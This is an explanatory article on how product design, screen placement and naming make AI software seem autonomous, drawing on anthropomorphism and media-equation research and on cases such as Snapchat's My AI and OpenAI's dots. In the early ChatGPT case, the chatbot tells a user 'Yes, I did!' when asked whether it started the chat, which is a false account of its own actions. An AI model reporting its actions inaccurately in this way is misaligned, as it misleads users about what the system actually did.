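# How product design makes ordinary software look like an autonomous agent

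## What it means for software to act on its own

Software has apparent autonomy when its design makes it look as if it acts on its own, although a rule, a timer or a person decided what happened. Psychologists were studying the habit of mind behind this impression long before chatbots existed, mostly under the name of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as thoughts, feelings or intentions to nonhuman things. The subject has become more practical now that companies sell AI products that differ widely in how much they do unsupervised. Some produce text only when a user types something, while others work towards a goal for hours while the user is away. The two kinds often share a name, a voice and a place on the screen, so a user can easily mistake one for the other.

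In September 2024, a user of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, posted a screenshot of a conversation that seemed to begin with the chatbot asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. When the user asked whether it had sent the first message, the chatbot replied "Yes, I did!" and said it had wanted to check in. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users*, quoted OpenAI's explanation that a message from the user had not sent properly and appeared blank, and that the model had responded to it anyway, either generically or from its stored memory of earlier chats. By this account, the chatbot was answering an incoming message as it always does, though it appeared to have decided to get in touch. The screenshot itself may not be genuine, because the developer Benjamin de Kraker showed that custom instructions and a deleted first message can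 produce a very similar log, but OpenAI acknowledged the fault and said it had fixed it. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) had first guessed that OpenAI was testing a new feature, and warned that a real feature of this kind might persuade some users that the chatbot wanted to talk to them in particular.

The chatbot's explanation did not help identify the cause. When similar reports recurred the following year, Cubbins (2025) described screenshots in which ChatGPT appeared to open a chat and, when questioned, produced the statement that it "cannot initiate contact". A language model generates such statements from the conversation, so neither answer is evidence of what happened on the company's servers. By then, a bug was also no longer the only possible cause, because OpenAI had added Tasks, which run prompts automatically and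 send notifications, and Pulse, a daily update that draws on past chats.

*Agency attribution* is a person's judgement that a system has intentions or acts of its own accord, whether or not it does. *Real autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. *Apparent autonomy* is the designed look described above. A system can have a lot of either kind of autonomy and little of the other. The reply to the blank message had a good deal of apparent autonomy and almost no real autonomy, while a program that reorganises a company's files overnight may have plenty of real autonomy without anyone thinking it has a will of its own.

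### Four questions about any action

Four questions help determine how autonomous an action really was: what started it, who set the goal, who chose the steps, and what the system could change without approval.

A trigger is the event or condition that makes a feature run, such as a click, a timer or an unanswered post. The goal may come from the user, from the company that built the product, or from an operator, meaning the person or company that sets up a system, gives it instructions and can stop it. The program may follow a list of steps somebody wrote or work them out itself. Permissions bear most directly on harm, because a system that can only show its plan to the user cannot do much damage unaided, however elaborate the plan is.

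Here are the answers for four familiar kinds of software.

| | What started it | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | What it could change without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete box | The user's typing | The user | The software, for one suggestion | Nothing until the user accepts |
| Chatbot that only replies | The user's message | The user | The software, within one reply | Only the text of the conversation |
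| Scheduled summary | A timer the user set earlier | The user, at set-up | Mostly the set-up; the software picks what to include | It can deliver the summary |
| AI agent with access to email | A request, a timer or an incoming message | The user in outline; the software may fill in the detail | The software | Whatever its permissions allow, which may include sending mail |

The autocomplete row is the simplest. Cursor's *Tab completion*, the help page for a programming tool, describes greyed-out text that appears ahead of the cursor. The user presses Tab to accept it, and presses Escape or keeps typing to reject it. The suggestion may be clever and cover several lines at once, but the four questions don't measure cleverness. The scheduled summary is nearly as simple, but it can look far more independent because it arrives when the user is doing something else and may have forgotten setting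 it up.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. It works out a course of action and can carry it through, for instance by finding an unpaid invoice, drafting a reminder and sending it. A chatbot that searches an inbox when its user asks is still a chatbot, because access to email does not by itself make software an agent.

These are points on a scale, and one product can occupy several of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September and October describe nearly the whole table under a single brand. In Codex, the company's coding tool, a feature called composer predictions suggests the user's next message. The user can accept the suggestion with Tab but must still send it. The brand also includes ordinary chat, automations that run on a schedule, and automations that start when something changes in a connected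 app, such as new information arriving in a channel. Finally, it includes "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer. The user gives them a goal and defines what they can do alone. Since late October, some users' dots have also sent them text messages unprompted. An unprompted message, which was a bug in 2024, may therefore now be an intended feature. Whether ChatGPT is autonomous depends on which part of it is meant, and on which occasion.

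OpenAI's Dots also show that software can rate high on one of the four questions and low on another. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working after the user leaves, but ask for approval before sensitive actions. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the checks they run between conversations are read-only. Dots therefore have a lot of freedom over the steps they take but rather little over consequences. OpenAI presents them as colourful, fuzzy characters the user can name. This doesn't change any of the four answers, but it may well affect what users believe about them.

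### Why people see minds in things

People readily see intention in moving objects, even when no computer is involved and the objects look nothing like a person. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen wrote a connected story, often about two men and a woman.

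Those 33 viewers also agreed that the shapes moved the door and that the door never moved the shapes. In fact, the shapes were pieces of cardboard on a glass plate, and somebody shifted them a short distance between exposures, following the filmmakers' plan. Two more groups watched the film, 36 people forwards and 44 backwards, and nearly all of them told stories about people too. But their questionnaires asked what kind of *person* each shape was, so only the first group shows how readily viewers see the shapes as people without prompting.

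These viewers were using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. To take this stance towards a thing is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett distinguished this from predicting by physics or by knowing what a thing's design makes it do. People can predict what an alarm clock will do just by knowing that it is an alarm clock. But a chess program's opponent cannot trace its calculations, and does much better by asking what a strong player would want to do next.

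Explaining a machine's move by a goal works as long as there is a reason behind the move. According to one of the designers of IBM's computer Deep Blue, as The Conversation relates it, a glitch in the first game of the 1997 match against world champion Garry Kasparov stopped the machine from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one. Kasparov apparently read the move as deep strategy. People can make the same error on a smaller scale with everyday software. A user who knows that a timer triggers a summary at eight can predict when it will arrive, but one who doesn't know about the timer has little to go on except what the software seems to want.

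People attribute different kinds of mind to different things. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. Answers to the 18 questions about mental capacities fell along two dimensions. *Experience* included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and other capacities to feel. *Agency* included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

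The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its Agency and only 0.22 with its Experience (1 would be a perfect match). How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Software that appears to plan might therefore attract blame, and software that appears to suffer might attract protection, though a single robot among 13 characters is weak evidence for any claim about software. Experience also accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and Agency for just 8. The number of dimensions is not settled either. Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau note in *Expanding the Mind Club* that most of this research used a limited set of characters, and their own three studies used 40. Agency in this research covers several mental abilities, so it is broader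 than the judgement that a system acted of its own accord.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of why the same person pats a car's dashboard one day and simply drives the next. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they apply that knowledge when something brings it to mind, such as a voice, a name or a pair of eyes. The second is *effectance motivation*, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Epley gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of a car when it starts but gets angry at it when it doesn't. Experiments on gadgets that behave unpredictably also support this factor. The third is *sociality motivation*, the wish for company. Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, is a clear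 case of apparent autonomy: it is a timer with a motor, and it rolls away so that the sleeper has to get up and catch it. In one study, lonelier people were more inclined to credit it with human traits.

Product designers influence all three. They choose a product's voice and name, decide how much of its workings to show, and can aim it at people who want company.

### Do people treat computers as people?

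From the early 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that the tendency goes well beyond faces and fuzzy characters. They took established findings about how people treat one another and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), a talk abstract, reported that people with plenty of computer experience judged machines by social rules, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. In the best-known experiment, on politeness, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on a different machine, much as they might with a colleague who asked in person. When asked afterwards, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Byron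 Reeves summed up the programme as the "media equation", the claim that media equal real life. The proposed explanation was that people respond "mindlessly" to social cues, out of habit, without considering where the cues come from.

Outside the laboratory the effect has been hard to find. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger ran an online questionnaire that 3,047 people completed. Some saw a photograph of a male researcher, some a female researcher and some only the study's logo, and half of each group got chatty, personal feedback in the first person. People should have presented themselves in a better light if such cues make a program feel like company, but they did not. The average number of embarrassing admissions, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 3.27 with impersonal wording and 3.30 with personal wording. The only predicted effect that appeared was on attitudes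 to gender, which were slightly more feminist with the woman's picture and slightly less so with the man's, and the researchers noted that a picture might do that merely by bringing the topic to mind. They suspected that students in a laboratory notice small cues more than people filling in a survey at home, because the students know they are in an experiment. A photograph of a researcher also points to a human being behind the questionnaire, so the study provides little evidence about whether people respond to the *program* as a social partner, which is the problem of source orientation.

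Shechtman and Horowitz made a more direct comparison in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They had 130 students discuss by text which salvaged items would matter most after a plane crash in the desert. Half believed their partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room, but everyone got replies from the same table of scripted responses. Those who believed their partner was human wrote more per comment (about 35 words against 28). They also made an average of 11.9 remarks that managed the relationship, such as compliments, advice, deference and insults, compared with 2.8 among those who believed it was a program. When the script was bossy, assertive students fought back only if they thought their partner was a person.

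This is a problem for the strong form of the media equation, because the words on the screen were identical and only belief made the difference. But the figure of 2.8 means that people still made some social remarks when they believed no one was there. Shechtman and Horowitz allowed that habit, the pull of conversational language or a kind of pretending might produce some of these remarks whatever people believe, and that the wish to build a relationship might add the rest when people think someone is there. Later attempts to repeat the classic findings have also had disappointing results. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar reran the politeness experiment on desktop computers, found no such effect, and suggested that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. If that is right, results from 1990s desktop computers are a poor guide to how people treat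 an AI agent in 2026, and could overstate or understate how socially they respond.

### Politeness, figures of speech and belief

Much of this disagreement comes from treating social behaviour, figures of speech and beliefs as the same thing. A person may type "please" to a chatbot, tell a colleague that it "got confused", and still say, if asked, that it is a program with no thoughts. The "please" is social behaviour and the remark is a figure of speech, so neither contradicts the stated belief. Nass's abstract blurred this distinction by describing the use of social rules as anthropomorphism. The later explanation, mindless habit, amounts to a retreat from that description, because someone who is polite out of habit need not think there is anyone to offend.

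People can describe objects as acting without believing that they do, as Heider and Simmel did when they wrote that cardboard triangles "fight" in their list of scenes. They explained that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too hard to follow. Some of their participants were plainly enjoying themselves, like the one who wrote of "lovers in the two-dimensional world" and cast the large triangle as the villain. Nobody asked the women whether they believed their descriptions. Research on children runs into the same difficulty, and *Imagining Others’ Minds*, an article on role play, notes that perceiving moving objects in mental terms may differ critically from explicitly ascribing mental states to them.

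Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, propose a clearer vocabulary for research on robots. They define humanlikeness as a property of the design and anthropomorphism as an inference by the observer, who may see more or less than the designer intended. They use personification for a way of representing things, as in rhetoric and metaphor. Agency attribution, as defined here, is also a judgement by the observer, so counting polite remarks or human pronouns gives only indirect evidence of it. Better evidence comes from what people expect the software to do next, or what they let it do unchecked.

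Whether any AI system really has intentions is disputed, but the four questions can be answered without settling that. On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is little more than behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail, so a capable agent might qualify. John Searle and others hold that a program which manipulates symbols has at most the outward form of understanding, however well it performs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement from December 2026, gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The process began without a request about the television. The user had handed over some general responsibility, and the software chose the refund as a way of meeting it and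 worked out the steps, but needed approval before contacting the shop about a refund. Philosophers who disagree about whether the dot wanted to save its user money can all accept this description.

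## How an assistant's place on the screen changes who seems to be speaking

A line of text on a phone could come from the phone, the app, the company that runs the app, or a person who works there. *Source orientation* is the term for which of these a user thinks they are interacting with. It affects how the user interprets the text. For example, "I can't help with that today" suggests a malfunction if it seems to come from the phone, a policy if it seems to come from Apple, and something closer to a refusal if it seems to come from Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Designers can't dictate which interpretation a user will choose, but they can influence it by where they place the words, because users already associate most places on a screen with a particular source.

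### The computer or the programmer?

In the early experiments on social behaviour towards computers, people who were polite to a computer may have had its programmer in mind, which would make their politeness sensible. A review of Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation* raised this concern, asking whether people attribute social behaviour to the medium or to whoever seems to have shaped it.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two studies to test whether people respond to the computer itself or to a person they imagine behind it. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer. The researchers told one group that they were dealing with computers and the other that they were interacting with the software's programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, the two groups should respond in the same way, but their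 responses differed significantly. The second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the groups differed again. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself as an independent source.

This is a good argument against the programmer theory, but it doesn't show that people think the software has intentions. A person can treat a bathroom scale as the source of a reading without believing that the scale has opinions. The studies also left out the company, which is the most important candidate for current products. Snap or Google can change an assistant overnight from its own servers, and a user who thinks only of the assistant may overlook the company's power to do this.

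People who see a computer as an independent source still don't treat it as they would a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer when told it was human than when told it was a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz had earlier found much the same in scripted conversations about the plane crash. People seem to treat the computer as a party to the conversation without feeling they need to impress it.

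### Choosing one source out of many

When a device is connected to the internet, there are more than two candidates for who or what the user is interacting with. In *Human-What Interaction?*, Solomon and Wash (2014) list hardware, operating systems, browsers, network equipment and servers, along with the engineers who designed them, the companies, other users and advertisers, all of which affect what happens on the screen. They argue that nobody can attend to all of these at once, so users orient themselves to a few at a time, and they propose a model of how users choose which ones. They built the model from earlier research and illustrated it with examples, so it is a theory, not an experimental result. But it explains how someone can know that a company runs a chatbot and still not think of the company while typing to it.

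Interviews about Siri suggest that people also differ in what they think is speaking. In *Voices in and of the Machine* (2019), the communication researcher Andrea Guzman distinguished between hearing Siri as a voice *in* the phone, separate from the device, and hearing it as the voice *of* the phone. The distinction could affect how people explain a strange answer, since someone who hears the voice of the phone will presumably think the phone is faulty, while someone who hears a separate voice could blame Siri instead.

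In *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, Guzman (2020) combined 46 interviews from a project on voice assistants with 27 about news-writing software to study how people described the difference between humans and computers. Autonomy was mentioned by 26 per cent of interviewees, and 18 per cent mentioned that people make computers. Guzman recruited the interviewees in public places in one Midwestern city, so the percentages are only a rough guide. One interviewee, Dolores, said that a computer can't think, "Well, that didn't work, so let me try something else." AI agents now do this routinely. A person who shares her view would have good reason to look for a human behind any surprising act by software, even though in 2026 there sometimes isn't one.

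The same person may also switch between views. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, a research review, summarises a 2019 study by Pradhan and colleagues in which people moved fluidly between treating voice assistants as human-like and treating them as objects. Their view depended on the kind of interaction, their wish for company, and where and when they spoke to the assistant. Simone Natale, who writes about AI and deception, argues that voice assistants do not need users to decide whether they are talking to a machine or a person, but "require them just to talk." If so, when asked who they think is speaking, users may form an opinion only in response to the question.

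The choice of source can still have practical effects in advertising. In 2017, users objected to advertisements on Google Home, a smart speaker. *Should Siri be a Source or Medium for Ads?* (2022) tested whether people would accept advertisements more readily if the assistant only passed them on, as a radio does. The 264 participants considered scenarios in which Siri was either the source of the advertisements or delivered them for a human spokesperson. Among people who used assistants mainly for information, Siri as the source lowered their sense of control over the interaction, which produced *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something seems to limit their freedom. Among those who used assistants for company, Siri as the source increased the feeling of a social presence and improved the experience. The study used scenarios rather than weeks of actual use, and adding a spokesperson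 changed who was speaking as well as what Siri was doing. Even so, the difference between the two groups suggests that the same role won't suit every user.

### Four places for the same model

A company can put the same language model behind a button in a document, a search box, a contact in a list of friends, or an account that posts in public. A particular kind of person usually occupies each of these places, and the company is more visible in some than in others.

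| Placement | Human role it normally belongs to | What the user can see of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Button inside a document | The writer, or an editor helping with the draft | The software maker's branding around the page, but usually nothing in the finished text |
| Search box | A librarian or an enquiry desk | The search company's name near the box, and often links to other people's pages |
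| Contact in a list of friends | A friend | Often just a name and picture in the same format as everybody else's, perhaps with a small label |
| Account that posts in public | A member of the public, or an organisation's spokesperson | A profile that may name the company, usually a click away from the post |

The document button looks the least like an independent agent because the user presses it and the result goes into the user's own text. Readers may also still treat the user as the author. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge the reasoning in comments, participants often said "human with AI assistance" left a human in charge and accountable. They saw "AI with human assistance" as fundamentally different, and they most disliked comments that gave no information about the source.

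But users may not hear words written in their voice as their own. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied software that rewrites a person's account of a difficult experience in a more helpful light, keeping it in the first person. Many participants still heard an outside adviser. Others objected that the software was speaking as them, especially when it made their feelings more positive. One participant complained, presumably figuratively, of the AI "twisting my words", and also dismissed its opinion "because it doesn't think".

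When an answer appears in a search box, users may see no one behind it and forget that a company decided what the system should favour. This seems a greater risk than that they will imagine a character with plans of its own. Guzman describes earlier work by Sundar and Nass, which proposed that people prefer a computer's selection of news stories because it seems more random and therefore less biased than an editor's. Sundar later called this the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people credit a computer's actions with objectivity. People may apply the same shortcut to an answer in a search box.

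Friends write first, remember things and sometimes fail to reply, so an unprompted message from a chatbot looks normal in a list of friends. A word processor that asked about the user's weekend would be alarming. Alerts may also contribute. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) suggest that people who rely on ringtones, message alerts and reminders may come to hear them as signs of a social actor. If a chatbot's messages arrive with the same sound as a sister's, the user can't use the sound to tell them apart.

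An account that posts in public also differs because most people who see a post did nothing to cause it. Someone who clicks a button, types a query or sends a message has normally seen the trigger, but someone who scrolls past a post by Grok, the chatbot with an account on X, or a comment by Meta AI in a Facebook group may see only the result. A user's request might have set everything off, and the answers to the four questions might be exactly the same as in a private chat, but the reader can't easily find out.

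An assistant's place on the screen probably matters most when the software fails. People assume that a button that does nothing is broken and that a search page that won't load is down. When a friend doesn't answer a message, they may think the friend is busy, offended or no longer interested. The same failed server request could therefore look like a technical fault behind a button or on a search page, but like a snub in a chat. This is an inference from those conventions, not an experimental finding, but something similar happened on Snapchat in August 2023.

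### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone else that spring. The chatbot ran on technology from OpenAI. Snap pinned it to the top of each user's conversation list, above the user's friends, and gave it a cartoon avatar much like theirs. At first, only paying subscribers could remove the chatbot.

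Snap put My AI at the top of the chat list, where a conversation normally appears because the user pinned it or used it recently. The company's role must have been obvious to anyone who tried to remove the chatbot and found that it would cost money. Users who left it alone had less to remind them that Snap had put it there.

On 15 August 2023, the account of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted a Story, a picture or video that disappears after a day. It lasted one second and showed a plain, two-toned image that some users took for a wall and a ceiling. The chatbot also did not reply to people's messages. Snap blamed a temporary outage and gave no details, so the exact cause is not publicly known. An outage explains the silence better than it explains the Story, because a system that is down does not usually publish things. An employee may have posted the image by accident during a test, or a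 fault may have published a placeholder, but other explanations also fit the known facts. The incident shows that a person or a system could post from the account without asking the users who saw the Story.

When My AI went silent, some people joked that even a robot had no time for them. The joke works because My AI appeared in a list of friends, where silence means that someone is ignoring you. A person only has to know this convention to make the joke, and need not believe that My AI had decided anything.

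Other users said they were frightened, for different reasons. Some worried that the picture showed their own ceiling, which would mean that the app had used their camera. This is a fear of surveillance, most obviously by Snap, and a person could have it without thinking the chatbot acted independently. Others wrote as if the chatbot had begun to act by itself, which is agency attribution if they meant it. The explanation "a temporary outage" addressed neither fear, because people worried about the camera needed to know where the image came from and what the app could access, while people worried about the chatbot needed to know what had triggered the post.

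These posts cannot show how many people believed that My AI had acted of its own accord. Users who weren't bothered had little reason to post, and those who did post had good reason to be funny or dramatic. A short post rarely shows whether its writer is serious, and nobody surveyed a representative sample of users about what they thought had happened. Users' later behaviour would be more informative. Someone who revoked the app's camera access probably took the surveillance theory seriously, and someone who stopped confiding in My AI may have taken the other theory seriously, though each might have had different reasons.

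The case does not isolate the effect of placement either. My AI had a name, a face and a chatty manner as well as a place among friends, and the Story, an unexplained picture of a ceiling, might have unsettled people wherever it appeared. The placement plausibly shaped how users described what happened, because they already had a way to talk about a contact who posts something odd and then stops replying, and it assumed that the contact was a person.

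### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only an assistant's position on the screen. Placement is the least tested of the design choices that can make software look autonomous. Researchers have mostly varied what they tell people about the source, as Sundar and Nass did.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed an upcoming personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. The researchers varied the delays before messages arrived to make the human label believable. They also analysed each participant's second message separately, because it followed only one reply and the conversation had had little chance to influence it. A study of where an assistant appears on the screen would need similar precautions, since people who take a chatbot for a friend may write to it differently, get different replies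 and so judge a different conversation.

Labels can also matter less than the style of the text they describe. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants could tell three styles of advice apart without labels. Adding correct labels made a significant overall difference on only one measure, how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation, and the difference was a modest 0.40 standard deviations. Wrong labels reduced the advantage of expert advice over AI advice on that measure. Placement may work similarly. Putting a chatbot's messages among those from friends might do little to disguise them if the prose is immediately recognisable. Placement might matter most when it contradicts a message's style, or when the message is too short to have one.

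A few studies come closer to testing the effect of location by changing the equipment. Lombard and Xu recount a 1993 experiment in which Nass and Steuer varied whether an evaluation session used the same voice or different voices, and whether the voices came from the same computer or different ones. The voices had more effect than the computers on how accurate and fair the session seemed. This counts against the idea that location matters much, although a laboratory computer, unlike a list of friends, is not a place where people usually appear. *The Effects of Modality, Device, and Task Differences on Perceived Human Likeness* (2019) points the other way, since people found a virtual assistant more human-like on a laptop than on a phone. But laptops and phones also differ in size and use, and human likeness is not the same as source orientation.

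Researchers have also tried reminding users of the company behind an assistant. In *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, families in a first study woke an Amazon Echo speaker by saying "Alexa", and families in a second study said "Amazon" instead. The first study had found that an assistant's perceived personality strongly affected how people engaged with it, and the researchers worried that a personality could become manipulative if it hid the brand behind the technology. Changing the wake word adds the company's name to every request but also removes the character's name, so the studies can't separate the effects of those two changes.

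This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could show the same replies, under the same name, to people using a document, a search box, a list of friends or a public feed, and then make the software fail in the same way in all four. They could ask participants what caused the failure, whom they would complain to and what they expected the software to do next, and record who withdrew any of the software's permissions.

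## What product names and advertising lead people to expect

People usually hear a product's name before they use the product, and most AI products are named after familiar objects and jobs. A *tool* does nothing until somebody uses it. An *assistant* takes instructions and works out some of the details. In an aircraft, a *copilot* is a qualified pilot who answers to the captain, so the name suggests considerable skill with a human in command. A *coworker* has their own duties and does them while everyone else is busy. An *agent* acts for somebody else, often out of that person's sight, as an estate agent does when showing a house.

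Someone who takes the terms "AI coworker" and "tool" literally will expect a coworker to start work and choose its steps unprompted, and a tool to do neither. People can infer less about what the software can change without approval. For example, one human assistant may send letters in the boss's name, while another with the same job title may only draft them.

The terms used for AI products have no agreed order from least to most autonomous. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes one scheme that sorts AI roles at work by the autonomy of the AI and the involvement of people. In it, a tool has little autonomy, while an assistant has a lot, with little human involvement. But the consultancy Gartner (2025) advises companies to use assistants for "simple retrieval" and agents where the work calls for decisions, which puts assistants well below agents.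 A buyer who sees the word "assistant" on a website can't tell which meaning the seller intends.

### Is "agent" a fair word?

The technical sense of "agent" describes what software does, and news reports use the word in much the same way. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), for example, describes agents as systems that "can autonomously complete goals and take action", which doesn't require the software to want anything. In philosophy, though, an agent is usually a being that acts on its intentions, and in a call centre an agent is an employee who talks to customers. A seller can therefore make a modest technical claim that a customer takes to mean the software has a mind or can replace an employee.

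The best argument for using the word "agent" anyway is that products which act create a problem that chatbots don't. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that when software sends an email or modifies a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the software should have acted at all. A wrong date that could have been corrected in a draft may bring twenty people to an empty room once the invitation is sent. A customer who thinks of the product as a chatbot may check only the wording. OpenAI's dots easily fit the technical definition of an agent, and "tool" would understate what they do.

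"Agent" is a fair word for products that plan and act, but a buyer can't tell from it which actions need approval. The word poorly describes software that only follows a script.

### Experiments on labels

Researchers were testing the effect of labels before "agent" became a selling point. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared ten terms that earlier studies had used for software that makes or supports decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first study, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one term with no further description and rated properties such as how complex it was, whether humans could control it and whether it "has intentions". In the second, 622 people read about a decision at work, either assigning maintenance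 jobs in a factory or evaluating a customer-service worker from recorded calls. One group read that a manager had made the decision, and each of the other groups read that it was made by software, described with one of six terms.

The choice of term affected how people perceived and evaluated the software, including how complex they thought it was and how much they trusted it. In the second study, all participants read that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention", so differences in trust probably did not come from different guesses about whether a person was checking. Langer and colleagues also found that people with more affinity for technology thought the software more competent but were less likely to see it as humanlike, so the two beliefs are evidently separate.

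The researchers suspected that labels matter most when people know little else about a system, as was often the case in earlier experiments. Someone reading an advertisement is usually in the same position. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a more recent experiment, supports the researchers' suspicion. It studied the label "AI-assisted" using Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long people take to hit a target of a given size and distance. The label raised how well people expected to perform, but had no effect on how well they did perform or on how demanding or usable they found the system. In a task like this, users can see almost at once how well they are doing. The user of an agent that works overnight has much less evidence of how well it is doing, so an inflated expectation might last longer.

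Neither study tested the word "agent", and there seems to be no direct test of it. Other researchers have described chatbots to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, and measured how warm and competent the chatbots seemed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports a closer test, in which some participants read that a hypothetical assistant called Corion was autonomous and others read that it was not. But a description tells people what an assistant does, which they would have to guess from a label. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would need to give people the same product, called an "assistant" for some and an "agent" for others, and record which actions they let it take unchecked.

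### Machines, tools and companions

The most detailed recent evidence on presentation concerns whole messages about AI rather than labels alone. It comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026). In November 2024, they recruited American adults with little knowledge of AI and analysed answers from 470 of them. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups watched videos of just under five minutes about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One video presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. The fourth group watched no video.

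The researchers based each video on one of Dennett's ways of predicting behaviour, using the physical stance for the machine video, the design stance for the tool video and the intentional stance for the companion video. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and advised viewers on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings". All three had the same narrator and a similar structure, including a passage on how models learn from data, but the model appeared as a labelled box in the machine and tool videos and as a robot in the companion video.

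Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. They also rated how humanlike the models were. The companion group gave higher ratings on most measures.

| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
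| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| "Emotional" capacities, which include intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 (no reliable difference) |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so participants were doing more than repeating what they had just heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings. Ratings for intentions and feelings were already close to the bottom of the scale and could not have dropped much, but ratings for cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall.

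The "emotional" row is the relevant one for agency attribution because that category includes having intentions and having free will. Chen and colleagues formed the three categories from patterns in the answers. The companion video raised the average for the emotional category by about half a point, to 2.15. Even after five minutes of hearing about a caring friend, most people in the group probably did not believe that language models have intentions of their own, though some may have become less sure that they don't.

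People who watched the tool video, however, trusted the models' outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine groups were also more confident than the no-video group that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Some of that confidence may come from the advice in the tool video rather than the idea of a tool. But a company that calls its product a tool to avoid making it sound human shouldn't assume that customers will check its output more carefully.

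Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 new participants to see whether the videos also affected people's behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving was possible and then mentioning a complete ban. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's.

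The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos barely changed overall reliance. Participants in all four groups agreed with Theta 74 to 77 per cent of the time. The machine video did make a difference when responses were contradictory. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85 per cent for consistent responses to 62 per cent for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 87 to 57 per cent among people who had watched the machine video. Learning how a model produces text may have made them more alert to text that didn't make sense. It did not help them spot answers that were wrong but coherent, which participants accepted at least as often as correct ones.

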